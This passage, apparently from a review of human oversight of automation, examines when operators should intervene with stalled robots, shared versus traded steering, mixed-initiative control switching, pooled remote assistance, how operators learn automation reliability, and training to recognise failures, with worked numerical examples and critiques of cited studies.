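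The analysis of area explored has the same problem, and its degrees of freedom imply that the researchers added only one robot-only run per mission. Its p-values are also inconsistent. The overall test of the four groups gave F = 2.97 and p = 0.036. With that F, no pair of groups could have a p-value below about 0.02 after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Yet the researchers report p-values below 0.001 for several pairs, which must come from some other calculation. The effect of expertise on exploration is therefore less certain than its effect on timing.

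Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A supervisor would therefore learn little about which interventions to trust by asking operators how confident they were.

### When waiting pays

One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how often the robot recovers and what the operator gives up to help.

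Suppose a robot has just stalled. There is a 30 per cent chance it is permanently stuck. Otherwise it will recover by itself at a rate of 0.1 per second, or after 10 seconds on average. Helping takes 20 seconds, during which the robot makes no progress.

The longer the robot stays still, the more likely it is to be permanently stuck. After t seconds, that probability is:

P(stuck) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.1t))

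Waiting another second costs one second. In return, there is a chance of about 0.1 × (1 − P(stuck)) that the robot recovers, which saves the 20 seconds needed to help it. The operator should therefore wait as long as:

0.1 × (1 − P(stuck)) × 20 > 1

This is true while the chance that the robot is stuck is below 0.5. The chance reaches 0.5 after 10 × ln(7/3), or about 8.5 seconds, and then the operator should help. The table shows the average time lost for different waits before she helps.

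| Longest wait before helping | Average time lost |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 s |
| 8.5 s | 18.5 s |
| 20 s | 19.9 s |
| 30 s | 22.3 s |
| 60 s | 31.0 s |

In this example, perfect timing saves only 1.5 seconds compared with helping at once, while waiting a full minute wastes more than 12 seconds. An operator who isn't sure how long to wait should err towards stepping in early, provided the help does no harm. Some of the novices' waypoints did harm, which is a reason to teach people how to help as well as when.

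If helping takes 10 seconds instead of 20, the operator should help at once, because waiting one more second saves at most 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7 seconds of helping on average. With these chances of recovery, waiting saves time overall only if helping takes more than about 14 seconds.

Danger is also a reason to intervene at once. Suppose that the robot has stalled on a slope, and every second until the operator takes over carries a 1 per cent chance of a slide that would lose 300 seconds. Each second of waiting then loses four seconds on average, one from the delay and three from the risk. The possible recovery saves at most 1.4 seconds, so she should act immediately, even though the robot will probably free itself if it doesn't slide.

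An operator with several robots may have to wait longer before helping one of them. If helping the first robot would also delay another by 20 seconds, the total time lost by helping doubles to 40 seconds. She should then wait until the chance that the first robot is stuck reaches 75 per cent, after about 19.5 seconds. This is one reason why the best time to intervene can't be a fixed property of the robot.

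When people should intervene also depends on what they believe about the robot. A novice who thought a stalled robot had a 60 per cent chance of being permanently stuck would be right, given that belief, to help immediately. Experienced users may have waited longer in the tunnels because they had seen the robot recover before.

### Failures without warning

Operators can at least see a stall, but in a silent failure the automation doesn't detect the problem and continues as normal. Operators then have to notice the danger unaided, and waiting for the automation to correct itself is pointless.

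George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, simulated such failures with 24 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, so the drivers controlled only the steering. In each of the eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected the rider, and would crash unless the driver intervened.

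The researchers compared shared and traded steering. In shared steering, the driver and the automation both applied force at the same time, and the driver could correct the car continuously. In traded steering, the automation gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared steering and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. The shortest time to collision, meaning how soon the two would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction, was 0.35 standard deviations longer (p = 0.03).

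Part of the difference in reaction time may be due to how the researchers measured it. They timed the first moment the driver's force opposed the car's with shared steering, and the moment the driver took control with traded steering. A driver who just held the wheel steady as the car began to turn might therefore have counted as reacting under shared steering. The result for time to collision does not have this problem, but it is much smaller and is one of eight comparisons between the two methods.

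Even so, the advantage of shared steering makes sense, because a driver who is already correcting the steering may need less time to intervene than one who hasn't been steering. But shared steering requires continuous involvement, so it can't help someone supervising several vehicles at once.

Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control over the car, so a driver's sense of control is not a reliable sign that they will intervene in time. George and colleagues had predicted that these drivers would report less control. They suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which may make drivers more aware of their own influence.

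These conditions were probably easier than those drivers would face on the road. George and colleagues warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, let them practise both kinds of steering, and included a failure in every automated trial. After many uneventful trips, the same drivers might not be watching when the car steered towards a motorcyclist.

### Robots that ask for help

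A robot that can recognise when it is in trouble can ask for help instead of relying on the operator to notice. Jiang and colleagues asked their participants which they preferred. All but two said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to make the request. Novices seemed especially keen, but the effect of expertise was not significant. The robot in the experiment never asked for help, so participants were stating a hypothetical preference, and the study did not test whether requests would have improved their results.

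In the waiting example, suppose the robot can detect immediately whether it is permanently stuck and requests help only if it is. The operator then spends 20 seconds helping in 30 per cent of cases, and in the rest the robot recovers after 10 seconds on average. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 seconds, compared with 18.5 for an operator who has to guess. If the robot requests help at every stall and the operator always responds at once, the loss rises to 20 seconds, so requesting help too readily can be worse than never requesting it.

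A larger benefit is that the operator can do something else until the robot requests help. That is safe only if the robot reliably makes a request when it has a problem. Many robots could detect that their wheels were turning without moving them forward. The robot that chose the long, familiar tunnel had no comparable sign that anything was wrong, so nothing would have triggered a request. Requests for help can reduce the work of watching for stalls, but they can't deal with failures the robot doesn't detect.

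### Letting either side switch control

Software can also switch control without the operator's approval. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested software that switches a robot between manual and autonomous driving. The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the expected speed from a route planner, and switches modes if the gap is too large. During the experiment, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser sensor at some points to make its autonomous driving worse, and at others gave the operator a mental rotation puzzle to make manual driving harder.

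Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back under three arrangements:

| Who could switch control | Average time | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Software only | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |

The operator-only runs took place seven months before the others, so lack of practice may explain why people were slower in them. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average. So few switches seem unlikely to account for the whole 45-second gain, although operators may have felt freer to concentrate on the puzzles because they knew the software would step in. One operator said the robot would do something meaningful even if completely neglected.

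Comparing the last two arrangements is fairer, because people tried both in the same later experiment and the researchers varied the order. Letting operators switch control as well saved 18 seconds compared with leaving switching to the software, but slightly increased their workload, presumably because they had to decide when to switch. This is some evidence that people add useful judgement even when software can change control by itself.

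When Chiou and colleagues used a real robot, they found that this arrangement creates a new problem. An operator may drive off the planned route on purpose, for example to inspect something. The software detects only that the robot has stopped making progress, so it takes control. The operator takes it back, and the two keep overriding each other.

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce these conflicts by giving the software information about the operator. A webcam tracked which way the operator's head was facing, and another program inferred where the operator was trying to go. If the operator looked away while the robot was moving under manual control, the software took over. If the operator was attentive and appeared to be exploring a place of interest, the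 software left them in control.

In a simulation with 13 people, conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 per run by the experimenters' count and from 9.0 to 3.9 by the participants' count. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. The printed p-value for collisions, 0.23, would not be significant, but it is probably a misprint because the test statistic corresponds to 0.023. Mission times did not differ significantly. The main benefit was therefore safety, which came from the software intervening about half as often.

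Operators also seem to switch less when they understand the software. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), ten people used a system in which either the operator or the robot could switch. Those who felt that they and the robot understood each other better switched less often and finished sooner. With so few people, this correlation is only suggestive, and the causation could run the other way, since a smooth mission may leave people feeling that they understood the robot.

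### Remote assistance

A remote operator can either steer and brake a vehicle over a data link (remote driving) or answer a question or suggest a route while the vehicle drives itself (remote assistance). Assistance needs less continuous attention, so one person may be able to help many more vehicles. It also works better over a slow connection, because a route that arrives half a second late is usually still useful, while a half-second delay in steering may cause a crash.

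In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) developed a system of this kind for pavement robots, such as delivery robots. The operator can type an instruction like "slow down", draw a path on the robot's camera image, or give an arrow for speed and direction. The robot follows the instruction while avoiding obstacles by itself. The researchers report that this reduced how often the robot needed human control by 44 per cent. However, the test used recorded video and a separate program to determine when a human would have had to take over, so the figure does not show how real operators would behave.

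The tests on real pavements covered 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. A human controlled the robot for 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 17 per cent for three other navigation systems. The published intervention rates are harder to believe and may contain an error in the units. They list 256 emergency interventions per 100 metres for one of the other systems, which is about one every 40 centimetres.

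The 1.7 per cent figure can't be used to calculate how many robots one person could run, because it leaves out the time a person spent watching the robot for safety throughout the trial. If operators can be busy for 70 per cent of their time, the calculation gives about 40 robots, which is more than anyone could watch that closely. It would work only if the robots reliably signalled whenever they needed help.

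The same condition applies to driverless cars, where the number of vehicles per remote assistant can mislead in another way. Fan-out calculations usually assume that each operator has their own vehicles, but remote assistants can work as a pool, with each request going to whoever is free. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute of an assistant's time. One assistant with 84 cars would be busy 70 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as queueing models usually assume, a car would wait about 2 minutes 20 seconds on average for a response.

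Ten assistants sharing 840 cars would be just as busy, still with 84 cars each, but the average wait would be only about 4 seconds. All ten would be busy for about 22 per cent of requests, and the car would then wait about 20 seconds on average. An operating company that gives only its number of cars per assistant therefore leaves out much of what a passenger or another road user would want to know. After the wait, the assistant also needs time to understand a scene they haven't been watching before they can give a useful answer.

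Averages can also hide the worst cases. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 200 of the 840 cars ask for help at once. Ten assistants, each taking a minute per request, would need 20 minutes to clear the queue, and some cars might block junctions while they wait. To prepare, a company could keep more assistants on call or design the cars to handle such events without help. A regulator assessing the service would need to know the longest waits as well as the average, and how the cars behave while they wait.

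## What operators learn from experience with the automation

An operator needs to know roughly how often a stalled robot frees itself in order to decide when to help it. Most operators estimate this by watching the robot work. The accuracy of their estimate depends on what they see, and supervising a machine keeps them from seeing much of the evidence.

### Learning from outcomes

Suppose an operator lets her ground vehicle fire at a distant enemy and the vehicle misses. She learns from this only if she notices the miss, decides whether poor aim caused it, adjusts her estimate of how often the vehicle hits, and uses the new estimate when the next distant target appears.

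An operator who takes over before the vehicle fires never finds out whether it would have hit. This makes undeserved distrust harder to correct than undeserved trust. Suppose operators should rely on a vehicle if it succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time, and this one succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each operator gives it three tries, then takes over for good unless it has succeeded at least twice. About one operator in ten will give up on this good vehicle (0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104) and never discover the mistake. If the vehicle succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of operators will keep using it after three tries, but they will continue to see it fail and can change their minds.

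Operators also have difficulty working out why automation fails. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Several described "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no apparent reason. One driver suspected the shadows of overpasses. Another wondered whether the front camera mistook the road ahead for a hole, but admitted that he didn't know what had caused the latest episodes. Neither had a way to check. A driver who wrongly blames shadows will watch the car closely under bridges and perhaps less closely where phantom braking is more likely.

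An operator may correct her estimate of the vehicle's success rate without changing how often she takes over. If she should take over only when the rate is below 60 per cent, learning that it is 85 per cent rather than 95 gives her no reason to do so more often. So if she takes over as often as before, researchers can't conclude that she has learned nothing.

### Failures too rare to learn from

If a machine fails once in 100 trials on average, and the trials are independent, an operator has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 100 trials (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A perfect record of that length is weak evidence of reliability, because even a machine that fails three times as often would produce one about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

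Small samples can also make a machine look worse than it is. About one operator in ten will see the same machine fail within the first ten trials (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). An operator who judged it by those trials alone would think it failed at least ten times as often as it does.

Automation can still surprise operators in places they know well. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. One user said that at intersections the car had crossed a hundred times, it would behave the same way 98 times and then do something different "out of the blue". At two surprises per 100 crossings, a driver would need about 34 crossings to have an even chance of seeing one.

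### Tracking reliability that changes

Learning is harder still when the machine's reliability changes without notice. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) re-analysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships on a map. After classifying each ship, the students saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the automation would be right next time.

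The automation's reliability changed after every 40 ships in some groups and only once in others:

| Experiment | How often the automation was right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or 75% throughout |
| 3 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The latest outcome also strongly affected their estimates, so one mistake could lower an estimate sharply even when the automation was as reliable as before.

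The simplest model of this kind of learning is the delta rule. After each outcome, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. A single rate could not reproduce both the sharp reactions to the latest outcome and the slow drift towards the true reliability. In the model that fitted best in seven of the eight groups, people keep two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They normally report the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed.

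In the group that started with 90 per cent reliability, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and people switched when the estimates were about 31 percentage points apart. Suppose that someone with these values starts with both estimates at 90 per cent:

| What the automation does | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gets one wrong | 87% | 59% | 87% |
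| Gets another wrong | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Gets one right | 85% | 60% | 85% |

Two mistakes in a row more than halve the reported estimate, and one success almost restores it. An experimenter who asked for the estimate at only one of these moments could badly misjudge what the person believed.

The slow estimate takes about 23 outcomes to close half the gap after a lasting change. An operator whose missions have six targets each would need almost four missions to see that many outcomes, even if she let the vehicle handle every target. The students had an advantage over her because they saw the correct answer every time, whatever they decided.

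People also learned in different ways. Among the students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7 and 47 per cent, depending on the group. This was especially common when reliability had temporarily dropped only from 90 to 70 per cent. Some of these students may not have noticed any change, and others may have moved the slider without much thought. In either case, the average learning curve would poorly predict how any one operator will respond to a small change.

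### Noticing a decline

Estimating how reliable a machine is differs from deciding that it has become worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to look for scratches on phone screens. Participants did at least 60 practice trials to learn how the aid normally performed. They then did 100 more and pressed a button if they thought the aid had deteriorated. Its accuracy started at 75 or 90 per cent and then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

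The researchers estimated how large a drop would lead people to press the button half the time. After 100 trials, the estimates were 2.5 points for the 75 per cent aid and 4.6 points for the 90 per cent aid. After 20 trials, they were 18 and 16 points, but these are extrapolations well beyond the drops tested. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

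But people with the less accurate aid were also more likely to report a decline that had not happened. According to the fitted model, when the aid's accuracy had not changed, a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials about 31 per cent of the time with the 75 per cent aid and about 9 per cent of the time with the 90 per cent aid. When accuracy had really dropped by 10 points, the figures were 91 and 94 per cent respectively. In signal detection terms, people with the more accurate aid were better at telling a decline from no decline, but less inclined to report one. A drop from 90 to 80 per cent should be easier to notice than a drop from 75 to 65 per cent, because the first doubles the number of errors and the second raises it by only two-fifths.

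These participants knew the aid might deteriorate, and watching for this was part of their job. An operator with four vehicles and a radio would probably need a larger drop, or more time, to notice the change.

Operators also learn what kind of mistake a machine makes, and may then overcorrect. In one experiment, people who experienced mostly false alarms relied too little on the automation when it raised an alarm and too much when it was silent. People who mostly saw the automation miss events did the opposite. Older adults adapted similarly but took longer. Training people to expect one kind of error could therefore leave them less prepared for the other.

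### Early failures and slow recovery

The classic experiments on changes in trust used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, used one of these experiments to compare trust with self-confidence. Trust rose steadily while the plant worked fairly well, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered soon afterwards. In later experiments with a simulated plant, operators lost trust after any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

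*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments that tracked operators' trust, self-confidence and use of the automatic controllers. Measuring all three helps to distinguish lasting distrust from confidence gained through manual practice, a distinction the published MITPAS results do not allow.

Trust may not recover as well when the automation is poor from the start. In a 2024 online experiment, people judged whether a mosaic of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an automated aid. The task was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49 and the image disappeared after 1.2 seconds. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 trials. For 45 others, it fell from 100 to 50 per cent. Trust declined in both groups, although the first group's aid was perfect by the end. In a second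 experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and reached 100 per cent in the fourth block. Their trust rose until that block, then levelled off.

The researchers concluded that people should not start using automation until it is reasonably reliable, at about 70 per cent. The advice is sensible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that first impressions last. Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right, and the colours were so evenly balanced that they could hardly check for themselves. Those who started with the 50 per cent aid may never have noticed that it improved. In the first block, people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it less than others trusted the 50 per cent aid, which suggests that the early ratings had little to do with accuracy.

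Under the delta rule, first impressions fade because recent outcomes count more than early ones. With a learning rate of 0.03, the latest of 100 outcomes counts about 20 times as much as the first. Fading and lasting first impressions can both occur, under different conditions. New evidence gradually replaces old if people keep seeing whether the machine was right, but the early evidence may be all they have if they get no feedback or respond to early failures by taking over. This lack of later evidence could explain why MITPAS operators who started with a bad vehicle did more manual driving.

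In the colour experiments, too, trust and successful reliance did not rise and fall together. People whose aid improved from 50 per cent accuracy became more accurate themselves, so they were probably following some of its advice even while their trust in it fell. People whose aid started at 70 per cent came to trust it more, but their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 per cent, even though they could have scored 100 per cent in the last three blocks by copying it every time.

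Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, studied how reliable people thought the automation was and whether they accepted its advice as separate outcomes. Drawing on that research, Tan and colleagues note that people may update their estimates of reliability without adjusting their acceptance of advice to match. A test of what operators have learned from experience therefore has to include their decisions.

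### What people bring with them

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people's general readiness to trust machines still predicted their trust in the aid after 40 trials with it, as did the aid's actual reliability. Two operators who have seen the same 40 outcomes may therefore rate their trust differently even if neither has overlooked anything.

Experience with other machines has a similar effect. Israelsen's survey, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes experiments by Riley in which 30 students and 34 professional pilots classified characters while doing another task. They could use an aid of varying reliability for the classification. The pilots used the aid more than the students did, but both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. The pilots' years of working with automation seem to have affected how much they used the aid more than how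 they learned about it.

People who expect a machine to be perfect may judge it too harshly once it fails. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives this as a possible reason why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. Telling new operators how often a good machine fails could keep them from taking the first error as a sign that something is wrong.

### Spillover between machines

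An operator who supervises several vehicles has to learn about each one. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated aircraft that flew to targets and labelled them as friendly or hostile. The students could inspect a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one aircraft labelled targets correctly only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three were always correct.

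Some students knew each aircraft's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer, while the others had neither. Among students without this information, those with a faulty aircraft trusted all four aircraft about equally and checked their photographs about equally often. Students who had the information gave the faulty aircraft a lower trust rating than the others, but their performance barely improved. Because these students had both kinds of information, the experiment can't show which one changed their ratings.

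An operator who distrusts every aircraft equally wastes checks and misses errors. Suppose one of four aircraft is faulty, and she checks half of the photographs from each. She catches half of the faulty aircraft's errors and learns nothing useful from the other three. If she checked every photograph from the faulty aircraft and none from the rest, she would do half as much checking and could catch all the errors. Lee and See's specificity matters for this kind of decision because her average trust in the four aircraft may be exactly right even when she spreads her checks evenly.

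Some spillover is reasonable at first, because if four vehicles run the same software, a failure in one is evidence that the others may have the same fault. A damaged camera on one vehicle, however, is little evidence about the others. The operator should judge each vehicle more on its own record as she gathers evidence about it, but she may not know what the vehicles have in common. Shaw proposes comparing teams of identical aircraft with mixed teams.

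Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had already made a similar comparison using simulated ground vehicles searching an office building. People adjusted their trust in and reliance on each of two aids according to its reliability, but one aid's reliability also biased their response to the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots. They were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error.

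### Software updates and machines that learn

A software update can make past experience misleading. Suppose a vehicle has hit half of its last 200 targets and an update raises its hit rate to 90 per cent. If the operator gives every outcome equal weight, after 50 more targets she will estimate the rate at 58 per cent (145 hits out of 250). If she knows about the update and counts only the outcomes that follow it, her estimate will be right on average, though based on only 50 outcomes. Reacting strongly to recent outcomes is useful after such a change, although it misleads people when a machine is stable.

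One driver interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues described having to "restart each trust again" after an update while finding out what the car could now do. Others said updates had improved particular faults, such as phantom braking, but that they needed time to adjust. If an update changed only how the car merges into traffic, drivers who start from nothing waste effort. A developer that knew what the update had changed could list the affected functions, so that drivers would know which of their old lessons still held.

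Some automation changes continually because it learns from its operator. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) compared a driving function that adjusted its speed based on drivers' earlier interventions with one that did not. Drivers intervened significantly less often with the learning version and described its driving as more natural. But several rated the non-learning version higher overall, mainly because the learning version did not show them what it was doing. For example, it could display a set speed of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of something the driver had done before.

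When the car and the driver are both learning, interventions may fall either because the car has adapted to the driver or because the driver has become used to the car. To tell which, researchers could freeze the software for some drives and see whether interventions keep falling.

The function also learned from every intervention, including accidental ones. Perry and Ammari's interviews suggest that accidental interventions are common. Drivers described switching off the automation by brushing the brake pedal or gripping the wheel in surprise. Software that treats each of these as an instruction could slow down at the same bend next time, and the driver would not know why.

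### What drivers teach themselves

People in both sets of interviews learned without formal instruction. The Full Self-Driving users had no structured introduction to supervising the car. Many learned from YouTube videos and online groups, one learned from her husband, and another let the car drive and saw what happened. Several had heard about phantom braking or awkward merges from other owners before they experienced these problems themselves.

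Sharing experience helps drivers learn about rare failures, since 1,000 drivers will together see many that one driver would miss. But people are more likely to post a video of a near miss than of an uneventful trip, so a driver can learn from these videos what may go wrong and where, but not how often. News reports have the same limitation. A driver in Perry and Ammari's study reconsidered her following distance after reading about a crash that Tesla blamed on the closest setting. She also said that other cars on her local roads would cut into any larger gap.

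Drivers formed rules from experience about what the car could detect. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive through large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that his car avoided only objects that looked like cones. Drivers can use such rules to decide when to take over, but relying on them is risky because the car may fail to detect an object it once avoided if the light is different.

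The most common adjustment was to use the automation selectively. Mukherjee and colleagues' participants tended to prefer highways and long trips, and several avoided city streets. One used it on a stretch of road where he knew it worked well. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, and it probably prevents many failures. But drivers who avoid city streets won't find out when an update has made the car safe there, or learn how to supervise it there if they ever have to.

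These accounts come from small groups of owners, most of whom drove Teslas, and many came from social media or online communities. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed drivers between March and July 2024, and the software has changed since. Interviews can show what drivers believe and how they came to believe it, but not whether they take over at the right times. Researchers would need records from the cars to check that, and only one of the 16 drivers in Perry and Ammari's study could share any.

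Drivers' own ability also changes with experience. One of the Full Self-Driving users felt nervous when he returned to manual driving, and another sometimes switched the system off "just to stay sharp". Under the expected-value rule, fading skill raises the threshold for intervening. In the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 40 to 60 per cent if the operator came to miss three times in ten, instead of once in ten, after taking over. She should then leave more to the vehicle, even though the vehicle has not improved.

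## Training operators to recognise failure

Operators who learn only from experience may not see a serious failure for a long time, and may not understand it when they do. An instructor can stage a dozen failures in an afternoon, explain each one and let trainees practise the remedy. In several experiments, such training helped people catch the first real failure, but mainly when the training had included that kind of failure.

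### The parts of the skill

MITRE's *Lessons lost* describes how Curry and Gai proposed in 1976 to divide the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. Errors occur at any of these steps when the operator's understanding of the system, formed by training and experience, doesn't match how it works. An operator supervising a vehicle must also decide whether the problem will clear by itself and when to hand control back.

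Suppose a ground vehicle stops firing. The operator has to notice, work out whether it has lost its target or its gun has jammed, decide whether to wait a few more seconds, choose a remedy, and return control once the vehicle can operate on its own. If she gets each of these five steps right nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, she will get the whole response right 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

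It therefore helps to find the weakest part before planning the training. An operator who does that part, identifying the fault, correctly half the time and each of the other four parts correctly 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 41 per cent of cases. Perfecting the other four would raise this only to 50 per cent, while improving her identification to 95 per cent would raise it to 77 per cent.

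The MITPAS training concentrated on identifying the fault and choosing the remedy. Freedy and colleagues taught operators to distinguish targeting failures from firing failures. A targeting failure called for selecting an enemy by hand or turning the vehicle, and a firing failure called for moving closer. Confusing the two wastes time, since moving closer probably does little for a vehicle that hasn't selected a target. Freedy and colleagues describe no exercises in judging whether a problem would clear by itself or when to hand back control.

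All 12 participants received this training, so the experiment can't show that it worked. Operators might have discovered without it, within a mission or two, that a vehicle hits more often from close range. Researchers could have tested this by teaching all the participants the controls but only half of them the symptoms, in sessions of equal length.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

The best evidence about exposure to failures comes from simulated process control, where operators supervise a largely automatic plant. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The operator sent a repair order, controlled the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair, and checked that everything was back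 to normal before switching off the alarm. The task includes most of the skill described above, but it doesn't test whether operators can tell when to wait, because these faults need a repair order.

The participants were 24 engineering students, who first practised managing faults by hand and learned to use the aid on a second day. The researchers warned them all that the aid might fail and told them to check the system themselves. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, it missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

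At the first missed fault, 80 per cent of those who had only heard the warning failed to react before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. The training was still valuable if the first failure in service could destroy a vehicle.

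The sample was small, and some results seem to be missing. After one exclusion, the group that only heard the warning should have had 12 members, but its percentages correspond to 8 out of 10 and 2 out of 9. Even if the two people missing from the first count had caught the fault, the same one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.03, so the main result probably holds.

The warning in this experiment was general. More specific information may work better, but the evidence for this is mostly about attitudes. *The more you know* found that malfunctions temporarily lowered drivers' trust in an automated car, and that explaining the system beforehand could prevent the drop. However, a driver whose trust stays steady may still take over too late.

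In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with the help of automatic target recognition. Those who were told the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more. Their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same whether that rate was low or high, while the readiness of people who weren't told varied with the rate. Telling people the rate can therefore change their decisions, but whether it improves them depends on whether that steady level of readiness suited the task.

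Some researchers want to go further and put drivers through icy roads and near-collisions in a simulator, as pilots practise emergencies, so that they learn when to trust the car and when to override it. This would cost more than showing them a video of the same events. Bahner and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the extra cost is worthwhile, because their trainees both saw the aid fail and had to find and repair the fault. A third group could have watched a recording of an instructor doing the repair. If that group had noticed the first fault the aid missed as often as the trainees who did the repair, seeing a failure would be enough to teach people to look for one.

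Practising the recovery is also meant to keep manual skills usable. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that automated different amounts of the work in a similar life-support simulation. People whose aid only diagnosed faults or recommended actions became better at stabilising the system by hand. People whose aid also carried out the actions did not improve in the same way. An operator trained only to spot failures may therefore be slow to correct them.

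### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues tested how people respond to a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, and whether an earlier one made them more careful. Half the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Nine of the 44 people without the earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail. An exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05. This is moderate evidence that experiencing one failure makes people less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis.

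The early failure also made people check the aid more thoroughly. Among those who worked with it for two hours, people who had seen it fail looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others looked at 92 per cent. Their checking stayed at that level even as their trust recovered, so a trainer who relied on trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

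But checking did not always help. Of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas people who noticed the error slowed down.

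Instructors who score trainees on how many readings they open may therefore teach them a routine they can complete without thinking. Asking trainees to say what each reading should be before they open it might force them to compare the expected value with the actual one. But this would take time, so it would suit rare, important decisions better than every alarm.

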